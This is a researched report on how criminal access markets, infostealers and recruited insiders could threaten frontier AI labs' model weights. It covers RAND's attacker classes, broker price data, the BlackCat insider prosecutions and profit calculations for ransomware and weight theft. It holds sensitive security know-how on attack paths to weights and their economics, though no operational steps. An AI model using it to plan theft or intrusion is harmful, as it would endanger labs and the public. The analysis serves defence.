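# Credential markets and insider recruitment as threats to AI model weights

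## What model weights are and how access to companies is traded

Criminals buy and sell access to companies, including stolen passwords, records of completed logins, working entry to corporate networks and the help of employees. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold the weights of those models, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief might want very much. Whether anything sold on criminal markets could lead to a copy of these weights depends on how much more access a buyer would need after purchasing a login, and on whether the people who buy logins have the skill and motive to get it.

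### Weights and their copies

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. A lab finds the weights by training, in which software repeatedly adjusts them using huge amounts of data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because they are the product of a lab's spending on chips, data and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

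Whoever copies the weights skips that expense. The thief still needs the model's architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal it, and computing power to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that this computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes the result as "immediate, deployable capability", meaning that the holder can run the model or train it further without doing any research. A lab can refuse a customer's request, watch for misuse and close an account, but it can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machines.

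Weight files are large because a model contains so many numbers. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would take about 44 hours to transfer over a connection of 100 megabits per second. RAND counts size as an advantage for the defender, since a lab can more easily notice or block such a large transfer. Size does not protect an architecture, which an engineer can memorize, or research know-how, the subject of the 2026 study. An employee could sell a training technique in one conversation.

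Size helps less if there are many copies, or if some of them are in badly guarded places. RAND considers five environments in which a lab has to protect a model:

- training, while the lab is still producing the weights;
- research, where staff experiment on the finished model;
- internal deployment, for the lab's own use;
- public deployment, where customers send text through an interface (an API) and get text back without touching the files;
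- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself.

A publicly deployed model is hard to secure because customers expect it to be online at all hours, so the lab can't isolate it from the internet. Partners add to the difficulty. In October 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it did not distribute its proprietary, unreleased weights beyond itself and Microsoft, and that others got access by API. Even under that fairly strict policy, the security of the weights depended on the staff and login systems of two companies.

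RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some thought a lab can't secure the weights without cutting the number to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters because each authorised person has a login that someone could steal, and an outsider could also try to bribe them.

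Unlike most other losses, the theft of model weights is irreversible. A company can change a leaked password or cancel a key, but it can't delete stolen weights from a thief's storage, and the thief can easily make more copies. Once a model is public, guarding the remaining copies no longer helps. RAND identifies at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best at the time, and arguably a second, citing press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

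### Entry, use and possession

A headline about a breach at an AI company can refer to events as different as someone entering its business systems, using a model without permission, or obtaining the model's weights.

An attacker who gets into a company's business systems reaches things like email, customer records or internal documents. For example, according to Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the hacking group ShinyHunters began a campaign in May 2025 in which it tricked companies into connecting a malicious app to the Salesforce accounts where they kept customer data, and stole more than a billion records. A frontier lab caught in such a campaign would have a serious privacy problem, but the attacker would not have its weights.

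An attacker with use of a model gets answers from it while it keeps running on the lab's machines. Someone with a stolen API key, the secret string that lets software use a model on an account holder's behalf, can send requests at the owner's expense until somebody cancels the key. The answers can also serve for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, and better outputs make the training cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long session so that a model can continue it. According to the security company Xint, the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, from one model to another, which could have made it cheaper to distill a rival.

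RAND includes distillation among the ways to attack weights because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. There is still good reason to count distillation as use of the model, since the distiller has to pay for training and ends up with an imitation, and the lab can cut off access to the model's outputs partway through.

Possessing a model means having its weight files. After a Meta model leaked, for example, people who downloaded it could run it on their own hardware regardless of what Meta did next.

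Getting into an AI company's network can be a first step towards stealing its model weights, and most of what criminals sell gets a buyer only that far. The intruder would still have to get from office systems to the systems that store the weights, obtain or bypass permission to read them, and move terabytes out before anyone stopped the transfer.

### Who sells access to whom

Much of the trade starts with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* describes schemes that emerged in 2025 in which infostealer operators recruit affiliates to spread the malware. The affiliates pay nothing up front and keep as much as 70 to 80% of the revenue. The stolen data is sold in bundles called logs. Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025) reports that groups sell logs by subscription, for tens to hundreds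 of dollars, through private channels on encrypted messaging apps.

Session tokens are among the more dangerous items in a log. A website issues one after a login so that the user does not have to log in again, and the token often stays valid for a long time even if the user is inactive. A buyer who uses the token may get into the account without a password or a second factor, because the victim has already supplied both.

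Initial access brokers get into company networks through stolen credentials, unpatched software or guessed passwords, set up a way to return, and sell that access. Brokers and data sellers don't always deliver what they advertise. Europol notes that many data sellers exaggerate, and that some of what they offer is fake or comes from old leaks. Sellers may also sell genuine data to several buyers, which can lead to several attacks on the same company. SANS, a security training organisation, most recently put tracked cryptocurrency payments to brokers at $14 million a year, up from around $1 million in 2020.

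 Those are only the payments that analysts could trace, so the true total is probably higher.

Ransomware affiliates are the brokers' best-known customers. An affiliate carries out attacks with a ransomware group's tools and shares the ransom with the group. Qilin, a dominant ransomware operation in 2025, lets its affiliates keep 80 to 85% of the ransom, according to Europol. The security company ZeroFox names Akira, BlackBasta and Conti among the groups known to have bought access instead of breaking in. Other groups buy very little because they write their own malware and carry out their own intrusions.

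States are in the market as well. Europol writes that hybrid threat actors, its term for groups that serve a state's interests, "just become customers among other customers". This may be the most important fact about the trade for model weights, because a buyer working for a state could have both the computing power to run a stolen model and a reason to keep quiet about having it. An affiliate, by contrast, looks for data that the victim will pay to keep private, and may have no use for the model itself.

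An outsider can recruit an employee or contractor to misuse their access through payment, persuasion or deception. The recruited insider can directly supply access that a broker would have to steal. Europol lists insiders, along with brokers, infostealers and phishing, as a way ransomware groups gain entry. The extortion group LAPSUS$, active from 2021, recruited insiders, used targeted phishing and hijacked phone numbers to breach companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Okta. Okta manages logins for other companies, so a breach there can affect its customers too.

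Security companies track this trade by counting listings on criminal forums (Rapid7, for example, studied five), but the most valuable access is probably never listed there. Europol says that sellers trade access to large international corporations and IT supply chains privately, possibly for a percentage of the buyer's earnings. Public broker listings fell between early 2025 and early 2026, and ZeroFox thinks private sales are a more likely explanation than a shrinking trade. So if no frontier lab appears in the public listings, that doesn't suggest that access to one is being sold, but it is only weak evidence against it.

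### RAND's classes of attack and attacker

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and a theft would usually need several in a row.

Twelve of the 38 fall into the three categories closest to the criminal trade:

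- **Compromising existing credentials** covers deceiving people into giving up access, guessing passwords, using exposed credentials, and widening access already gained.
- **Supply chain attacks** work through the services and equipment a lab uses, the outside code it builds into its own, or vendors that hold its information.
- **Human intelligence** includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the lab.

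The remaining categories include software flaws, weak access controls, physical break-ins and attacks specific to AI systems. RAND warns that strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another. A lab with fully updated software could still lose its weights if an engineer takes a bribe.

The experts also scored how feasible each vector is for different attackers, from 1 to 5. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it contributes directly to stealing weights, even if the attacker still has much left to do. A high score for stolen credentials therefore doesn't measure how likely a frontier lab is to have its model stolen.

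RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions, which describe the rough size of a single operation.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
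| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million for the syndicate | Major infrastructure but no access; or, for the insider, significant access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
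| OC5, top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations, but only that one could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable.

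OC3, the class that matters most for criminal markets, includes both syndicates and insiders. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Under the definitions, an attacker also either starts with access or lacks it, but a market lets attackers buy it. The OC2 attacker starts with no access but has $10,000, and the average access listing in 2025 was priced at about $671, according to SANS. That average is a poor guide to the price of access to a frontier lab, if any were for sale. Still, buying access can give a modest attacker a starting position that the definition rules out. A syndicate that pays an insider goes further by combining the two kinds of attacker in OC3, adding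 the insider's access to its own money and skill.

RAND partly allows for this in its advice for SL3. It tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, and it expects measures against insiders to also work against outsiders who impersonate insiders or take over their devices.

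## Prices of stolen network access on criminal forums

Chapman's *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* (2026) gives an average price of about $671 for access to a company's network in 2025, while Rapid7 calculated an average of $113,275 for the second half of that year. RAND's OC2 attacker, who has $10,000, could buy entry to fourteen companies at the first price but none at the second. If the lower figure is closer to what buyers pay, almost anyone could afford a first step into an AI company's network, whereas the higher figure would limit access mostly to syndicates and states.

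### What Rapid7 counted

Rapid7's analysts read the forum threads in which brokers advertise access, and record the type of access, the privileges that come with it, the victim's country, industry and revenue, and the base price. Rapid7's *Compromise for Sale* (2025) covers three forums, Exploit, XSS and BreachForums, over the second half of 2024. About 60% of the listings involved one of three things:

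- VPN logins (23.5%), which connect a remote worker to a company's internal network;
- domain user accounts (19.9%), the ordinary staff accounts on such a network;
- RDP (16.7%), the Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets someone operate a Windows computer from a distance.

More than 70% of listings included some privileges inside the network as well as a way in. Rapid7 finds some hope in this, because a broker needs time inside a network to gain privileges, which gives the victim a chance to find the intruder before a buyer arrives.

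A year later, Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) added two more forums, DarkForums and RAMP. Its counts for the second half of 2025 total 530 threads.

| Forum | Threads, second half of 2025 | In the 2024 data? | Average asking price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkForums | 221 | No | Highest of the five "by a very large margin" |
| RAMP | 208 | No | Almost $6,400 |
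| Exploit | 53 | Yes | About six times the 2024 level |
| Breached (formerly BreachForums) | 30 | Yes | Half the 2024 level |
| XSS | 18 | Yes | Too few threads to analyse |

The two added forums supplied 81% of the threads, while trade on the original three had shrunk. In the 2024 data, XSS had almost 200 threads, and Breached had about twice as many as it did in 2025.

A few sellers can change these numbers a lot, so a fall in listings may only mean that one prolific seller has stopped posting. Two accounts posted 78.8% of the RAMP threads that Rapid7 analysed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*, a single account made up 19% of sales on BreachForums in the 2024 data. Police arrested the account's alleged owner in early 2025, and Rapid7 thinks the forum's decline is likely due to the disappearance of dominant sellers like this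 one.

In the 2025 data, RDP was the most common type of access (21.2%), followed by VPN (12.8%) and RDWeb (11.2%), a web page through which staff reach remote desktops. The most common privilege level was domain user (42.9%), followed by domain administrator (32.1%), who controls accounts and computers across a company's Windows network, and local administrator (12.5%), who controls one machine. These shares are based on about 429 offers for access types and 336 for privileges, rather than all 530 threads. They are also hard to compare with the previous year's because Rapid7 then listed domain accounts as a type of access, alongside VPN and RDP.

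A domain administrator's account would be the most useful of these to someone looking for model weights. It might still not give access to the weights, since a lab can store them on machines that are outside the office network and require separate logins.

Government bodies were the most common victims in 2025, with 14.2% of offers, ahead of retail (13.1%) and information technology (10.8%). A year earlier, financial services and IT had led, and few offers involved government or retail. Rapid7 says the rankings probably differ because it added DarkForums, where many sellers offer access to government networks. The two rankings are therefore not good evidence that brokers switched from banks to ministries. The change in forums also makes the average prices hard to compare between the two years.

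### The rise from $2,726 to $113,275

Rapid7 reports that the average base price went from $2,726 to $113,275, an increase of about 4,055%, and takes this to mean that brokers are finding ways into larger organisations and have become "much greedier". It also says that DarkForums had an especially strong effect on the average. It gives no average for DarkForums itself, but the other numbers allow a rough estimate:

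1. At an average of $113,275, the 530 threads asked for about $60.0 million in total.
2. RAMP's 208 threads, at $6,400 each, account for about $1.3 million of that.
3. If the 101 threads on Exploit, Breached and XSS also averaged $6,400, they account for another $0.6 million.
4. That leaves $58.1 million for the 221 threads on DarkForums, or about $263,000 each.

The estimate assumes that every thread listed exactly one price, that Rapid7 averaged over threads and not over forums, and that prices on the three older forums weren't very high. The last assumption has little effect, since the DarkForums figure would fall only to about $243,000 even if threads on the older forums had averaged $50,000.

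The assumption about prices is less certain. Rapid7's earlier study of RAMP, *Selling Ransomware Breaches* (2024), recorded some prices as unknown and noted that sellers had also posted some of the offers on other forums. If only half of the DarkForums threads in 2025 carried a price, but all threads on the other forums did, the DarkForums average would be about $412,000. If all DarkForums threads carried a price, but only half of the others did, it would be about $188,000. If Rapid7 averaged the five forum averages, the DarkForums average would be around $540,000. In all three cases, sellers on DarkForums asked for at least roughly 30 times as much as sellers on RAMP.

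This is odd, because Rapid7 describes DarkForums as a place with fairly open registration, where newer criminals sell "low- to mid-tier" access. RAMP is invitation-only and attracts ransomware affiliates, so one would expect better access and higher prices there. A few extreme listings could explain the result, since six threads asking $10 million each would add up to $60 million. Some sellers may also have been asking for more than they could realistically get.

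Exploit and Breached, the two forums that appear in both years, had only 83 threads between them. Prices rose about sixfold on Exploit and halved on Breached. RAMP's $6,400 is more than twice the old average of $2,726, but that average did not include RAMP. So there is some evidence that sellers on one established forum ask for more than they used to, but no good evidence of a fortyfold rise in the price of access.

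### Asking prices, typical prices and payments

Even the 2024 average of $2,726 was well above what most sellers seem to have asked. According to Rapid7, nearly 40% of listings were between $500 and $1,000, so the rest must have averaged around $4,000. A few high prices can raise the average substantially while barely changing the median, the price in the middle of the list. In a list of 100 offers, one seller asking $100,000 adds about $1,000 to the average.

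Other data suggest that ordinary access has become cheaper. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* cites figures from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention company, showing that the average price for access to a victim fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Chapman's $671 for 2025 fits that decline. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation, AI tools and the flood of infostealer logs, which have produced an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to do much with. It adds that verified access with high privileges still sells at a premium. SOCRadar, another security company, has seen corporate access listed for anywhere from hundreds of dollars to six figures. Rapid7 could therefore be right that the top of the market has become more expensive, even though its average can't show it.

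These are all asking prices. News reports often call listings "sales", as Infosecurity Magazine does, but a listing may not sell, or may sell only after haggling. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) covers about five months of 2021 in a related market, a site that sold stolen user profiles, which are bundles of data that let a buyer impersonate someone online. Of the 17,171 profiles in its sample, between 10.5% and 14.7% sold. The profiles cost about $27 on average, and buyers of access to company networks may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to count listings as sales.

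Payments are a better guide than asking prices to what buyers spend. Chainalysis traced $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025, about the same as in 2024. The asking prices in Rapid7's 530 threads add up to more than four times that, though the threads cover only six months. Unless brokers received tens of millions of dollars that Chainalysis could not trace, most of the expensive offers either didn't sell or sold for much less than the asking price.

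For 2024, by contrast, Cyjax's *Initial Access Broker Market 2024 in Review* added up the minimum prices of all the listings it saw on prominent English- and Russian-language forums and got $6.3 million, less than half of what Chainalysis traced. Private sales probably make up much of the difference.

The $14 million includes money that brokers pay each other, so access that is resold can be counted twice. The total may also miss some payments. Chainalysis expects it to grow as it links more wallets to brokers, and some sellers on RAMP take a share of the buyer's later revenue, which might not look like a payment to a broker. Still, the traced payments seem to reflect real purchases. Chainalysis found that ransomware payments rose above their normal level in the 30 days after unusually large payments to brokers.

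An attacker with a modest budget could probably buy some kind of working login at some company for several hundred to a few thousand dollars. Administrator rights at a company the attacker chose would cost more, and may not be for sale.

### Pricing by the victim's revenue

Brokers rarely name the company whose network access they are selling, since that could alert the victim before the sale. According to Cyberint, a security company owned by Check Point, they usually give the victim's location, industry and revenue, along with the type of access and its privileges. ZeroFox adds that listings may describe the security software on the network. Revenue helps ransomware buyers estimate how large a ransom the victim could pay, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that brokers in the 2024 data used it to justify their prices. Brokers look up the revenue figures online, so the figures may be wrong.

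Asking prices are only loosely related to victims' revenue. In Rapid7's 2024 data, victims had an average claimed revenue of $2.232 billion, and the asking price was about $1.20 per million dollars of revenue. The listings that Cyjax added up come to about $2.10 per million. On RAMP in late 2025, where victims' revenue averaged about $440 million, the rate was about $14.50. On Exploit, the average claimed revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million while prices rose sixfold. Access privileges, the seller's reputation and the choice of forum evidently also affect prices considerably.

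If such a market priced an AI lab with $10 billion in annual revenue at these rates, access to its network would be listed for between about $12,000 and $145,000. By comparison, RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. A company's revenue is a poor guide to what a copy of its model would be worth to a rival or a government. Access to a young lab with an excellent model but few customers might be listed for even less, because its revenue would be low.

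The low price is mostly justified, because a login to the business systems is only a first step towards the weights. The more worrying case is a broker who doesn't realise what a login leads to and might sell it cheaply. A broker who did realise could ask for much more, and would have good reason to approach a few rich buyers privately.

Mispricing may be worse in the sale of infected computers. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) found that prices on Genesis Market, a site that sold access to victims of malware, rose with the number of online services for which the victim's credentials had been stolen. Each service added about five cents to a base price of $6.26, and the victim's country made no difference. By that formula, a computer with stolen logins for 100 services would cost about $11, even if it belonged to an engineer at a frontier lab.

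At such prices, the hard part for a buyer was finding the engineer among thousands of other victims. This may be getting easier. *Cybercrime forums now sell victims' profiles, not just their passwords* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a new service that adds a description of each infected computer's apparent owner, their workplace and any data that might be valuable. Buyers can search the descriptions in ordinary language, so someone interested in AI companies could look for their employees directly and ignore revenue. Sellers could also use the descriptions to raise their prices.

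### Listings that involve AI companies

There is no publicly documented listing of network access to a frontier lab. The closest match is an August 2024 offer described in a short web post, *[Access For Sale] AI Company for 15k*. The seller claimed to have access to several of an unnamed AI company's services, including its Shopify store, Cloudflare account, Microsoft logins and payment systems, and asked for $15,000, negotiable. The post does not confirm the seller's claims.

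With a stated revenue of $4 million or more, this company was almost certainly not a frontier lab, and nothing in the offer suggests access to a model's weights. The price is high for a company of that size, at up to $3,750 per million dollars of revenue, about 260 times the rate on RAMP. The access to payment systems might explain the high price, since a criminal could use it to make money without demanding a ransom.

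In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP offered about five gigabytes of files from the French AI company Mistral for up to $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group had put an infostealer into a widely used free software package. It said it had taken 450 repositories, including code for training, testing and running models. Mistral confirmed that a code management system had been compromised, but said that the data was not part of its core repositories and that the attackers had not reached its hosted services, user data or research environments.

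TeamPCP was selling files it had already copied, not access to Mistral's network. It did not claim to have weights, and five gigabytes would be far too small to hold those of a large model. The code could still have been useful to a competitor, because it may contain the kind of research know-how that RAND's 2026 study is about. The group seems to have expected limited demand, since it asked for at most $25,000 and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody bought it within a week.

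On September 17, 2026, someone again advertised Mistral source code on a criminal forum. The company denied any intrusion, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reports that the code closely resembled the material from May. If it was the same code, a count of listings would include one theft from an AI company twice.

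A real listing for a frontier lab might also go unrecognised. The seller would probably leave out the lab's name, and an analyst would then file the offer under a broad heading such as information technology. Other studies use categories that are no finer. Comparitech's *Inside RAMP*, which draws on a leaked copy of the RAMP forum's database with 333 access threads, groups technology and telecommunications companies together and finds 11 listings for them.

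### Private sales and state buyers

Darkweb IQ also counts access that brokers offer privately. Its monthly figures, which Chainalysis reproduces, add up to 4,401 private offers in the second half of 2025, about eight times the number of threads that Rapid7 found on five forums in the same period. The two companies may not define an offer in the same way, but private offers are clearly a substantial part of the market. Darkweb IQ could count only the offers it had some way of seeing, so a deal between a broker and one trusted customer might not appear in either count.

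The monthly figures give little support to ZeroFox's view that brokers have been moving from public forums to private sales. Private offers rose from 646 in January 2025 to 1,127 in June, fell to 460 in November, and stood at 675 in January 2026, only 4% higher than a year earlier. Brokers may, however, have moved to channels that Darkweb IQ can't see.

Forum data contain less information about buyers than about sellers and prices. Cyberint and Europol both count state-sponsored groups among the buyers, and Geller's *Initial access brokers involved in more attacks, including on critical infrastructure* reports Check Point's finding that the growth of the trade has made it easier for advanced attackers to outsource the early stages of an intrusion. But a forum thread shows a seller, a description and an asking price, and the buyer can settle the rest in private messages. Tracing payments helps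 identify the buyer only if analysts already know whose wallet the money came from. An intelligence service that used an intermediary to pay a broker a few thousand dollars for a login at an AI company would probably look like a ransomware affiliate.

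## How ransomware affiliates earn money: the BlackCat prosecutions

Whether ransomware affiliates would target a model's weights depends partly on how much they could earn from an ordinary victim with the same effort. Court cases, seized servers and leaked databases give a rough idea of those earnings.

### Who does the work and who gets the ransom

Aurora Johnson of the security company SpyCloud, interviewed in Pandagle's *Facing Hardened Defenses vs Easy Incentives* (2026), says a single ransomware attack may involve up to five separate parties: a malware developer, a team that spreads the malware, an access broker, an affiliate and the ransomware group. The group writes the ransomware and runs the websites for negotiating with victims and publishing their data. The affiliate gets into the victim's network, copies or encrypts the files, and usually negotiates the ransom.

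The affiliate normally gets most of the ransom. BlackCat, also called ALPHV, took 20% from the affiliates described below. LockBit, for years one of the largest groups, advertised the same rate, which researchers have confirmed from public records of Bitcoin payments. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) cites research on another group, Conti, whose rate varied from 5 to 40% but was mostly 20%. The paper's own data, covering more than $900 million in ransoms, show that affiliates tend to keep a larger percentage of larger ransoms. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of Conti's finances, reports that the group DarkSide also varied its share with the size of the ransom.

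Many affiliates never receive a ransom. When police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, they identified 194 affiliates. Up to 114 of them had paid thousands to join but had apparently earned nothing, according to *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, from Britain's National Crime Agency. LockBit later opened a cheaper tier for $777. A leaked database from the rebuilt operation listed 75 users, 62 of whom LockBit had labelled as newbies, according to *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025).

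### Goldberg, Martin and Martino

In 2023, three Americans who worked in cybersecurity became BlackCat affiliates. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response, the work of investigating and containing attacks, at Sygnia. Angelo Martino worked at DigitalMint, where he negotiated with ransomware groups on behalf of clients. Kevin Martin became a negotiator there after the conspiracy had begun.

Martino obtained the BlackCat affiliate account that the three men shared. Goldberg provided initial access to victims' networks, according to Information Age's *Cybersecurity professionals jailed for ransom attacks*. They attacked five companies. CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat* lists them as a medical company, a pharmaceutical company, a doctor's office, an engineering company and a drone manufacturer. Only the medical company paid. The men first demanded $10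 million and settled for about $1.2 million in Bitcoin.

After BlackCat took its 20%, about $960,000 remained, or $320,000 for each of the three if they split it equally. Goldberg allegedly told the FBI that he received $200,000 and had taken part to get out of debt. He and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and were each sentenced to four years in prison at the end of April 2026, as the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* reports.

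Martino also betrayed five DigitalMint clients that BlackCat affiliates had attacked. While negotiating for them, he told the attackers how much each client was prepared to pay and how much its insurance would cover, and the attackers paid him for the information. The five ransoms totaled $75.3 million, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*. A nonprofit paid nearly $26.8 million and a financial services company nearly $25.7 million. A hospitality company offered $1 million but paid almost $16.5 million after Martino told the attackers to keep refusing offers until he found out its limit.

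Nobody can know how much Martino's help raised these ransoms, but he was clearly well paid, since law enforcement seized about $10 million in assets from him, including two houses and a fishing boat. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

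A supplier's employee betrayed the five clients, so screening their own staff would not have helped. DigitalMint ran background checks, but court records show that Martino was already involved in crime when it hired him in 2022. The company now requires negotiators to use platforms that it can log and audit, and one of its founders oversees every negotiation, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. Logging might not have caught Martino, because he gave his advice through separate channels that only he and the BlackCat side could use.

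### The Change Healthcare ransom

In the typical payment that Cable and colleagues describe, the ransomware group's operator receives the ransom and then divides it. The affiliate has to trust the operator to pay, because it can't go to court if the group keeps the money.

In February 2024, a BlackCat affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American health company UnitedHealth, which paid a ransom of $22 million. An 80% share would have been $17.6 million. In March, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the affiliate, known as Notchy, had complained on a criminal forum that BlackCat kept the whole ransom. BlackCat shut down within days. Notchy claimed to still have the stolen data, and in April another group, RansomHub, demanded a second ransom for it. Much of this account comes from Notchy, a criminal with a grievance, but the shutdown and the second demand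 are consistent with it.

Groups also break their promises to victims. The National Crime Agency found that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim paid, and according to *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024), even its affiliates did not know this. LockBit also kept an affiliate it had publicly claimed to have expelled for attacking a children's hospital, and that affiliate built 127 more attacks.

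Sometimes a group loses control of data it has stolen. In June 2026, a new group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, reports that someone purportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of them. Coveware argues that such outcomes are more common than victims' advisers tend to suggest.

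### What an attack is worth to an affiliate

The expected profit from one attempted attack is:

*chance of a successful intrusion × chance of payment × ransom × affiliate's share − price of access − labour*

The share of LockBit attacks that led to negotiation is a rough proxy for the chance that an intrusion succeeds. LockBit's affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and at least 2,110 victims, or about 30%, entered some kind of negotiation. This figure may be too low because some victims never reply to a ransom note, or too high because an affiliate who fails to get into a network might never build an attack for it.

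The affiliate's share is 80%, and access costs $439, the average asking price in early 2026. Labour is assumed to cost $4,000, or two weeks of one person's time at $50 an hour, because there is no good public figure for it.

Estimates of the other two terms vary greatly. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis' figures for 2025, a payment rate of 28% and a median payment of $59,565. Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) covers 29 negotiations that the security company GuidePoint handled in the third quarter of 2026. Just under 21% of those clients paid, and their average payment was $321,000. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of cases in the same quarter ended without a payment, and that the average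 payment was $1,025,278.

| Payment figures from | Chance of payment | Ransom | Expected income per attempt | Expected profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 28% | $59,565 (median) | $4,000 | −$400 |
| GuidePoint | 21% | $321,000 (average) | $16,200 | $11,700 |
| Coveware | 20% | $1,025,278 (average) | $49,200 | $44,800 |

The Chainalysis row is probably too pessimistic because it uses the median ransom. An expected value should use the average, which is probably well above the median. The other two rows are probably too optimistic for a typical affiliate because they are based on companies that hired professional negotiators, which tend to be in serious trouble and able to pay.

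Data on LockBit's American victims can be used to check these estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites about 1,700 attacks and $91 million in ransoms between January 2020 and May 2023. That is around $53,500 per attack, including attacks that earned nothing. Affiliates kept 80%, or about $42,800. If only 30% of attempts became attacks, each attempt earned affiliates an average of about $12,800 before costs, which is close to the figure in the GuidePoint row.

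Goldberg, Martin and Martino did much better than any of these estimates. They attacked five companies and earned an average of $192,000 per company, even though only one paid, which is an ordinary rate. They were skilled but also lucky, since they would have earned nothing if the medical company had not paid.

The price of access barely affects expected profit in any row. If access were ten times more expensive, an affiliate with Coveware's figures would still expect to make about $41,000 per attempt. The size of the ransom matters most, so affiliates have good reason to look for rich victims, such as frontier labs.

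### The same calculation for model weights

For weights, the first term becomes the chance that an attempt ends with a complete copy of the model. No public data exist to estimate this chance, so it is better to ask how high it would have to be for the attempt to be profitable. Suppose an attempt costs $1 million, the maximum budget for one operation under RAND's definition of a crime syndicate. Criminals sometimes make large investments. According to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), the CL0P gang reportedly paid a few hundred thousand dollars for the software exploit behind its first mass data theft in 2021.

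If the thieves demand a ransom from the lab, the closest comparison is extortion in which attackers steal data but don't encrypt it, because the lab still has its own copy of the model. Only 15% of victims of this kind of extortion paid in the second quarter of 2026, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), which uses data from Coveware, a company Veeam owns. At that rate, and with a ransom as large as Change Healthcare's, a successful theft would be worth an average of 15% × $22 million × 80%, or $2.6 million. The attempt would then need a 38% chance of success to break even, which seems very high for a syndicate attacking a frontier lab.

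A lab might pay far more than $22 million to keep its best model secret. At a purely hypothetical ransom of $200 million, a 4% chance of success would be enough. But a lab would have reason to doubt that paying would help, and victims in general have become less willing to pay. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of the companies in CL0P's 2021 campaign paid, compared with about 2.5% in the gang's much larger MOVEit campaign of 2023. Coveware recorded no payments after the Cleo campaign of 2024.

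Stolen model weights have no known market price. Suppose a buyer would pay $7.8 million, a tenth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and the thieves didn't have to share it with a ransomware group. If they already had a buyer, they would break even with a 13% chance of stealing the weights. If they had only a one in ten chance of finding a buyer afterwards, they would expect to lose money even if the theft were certain to succeed.

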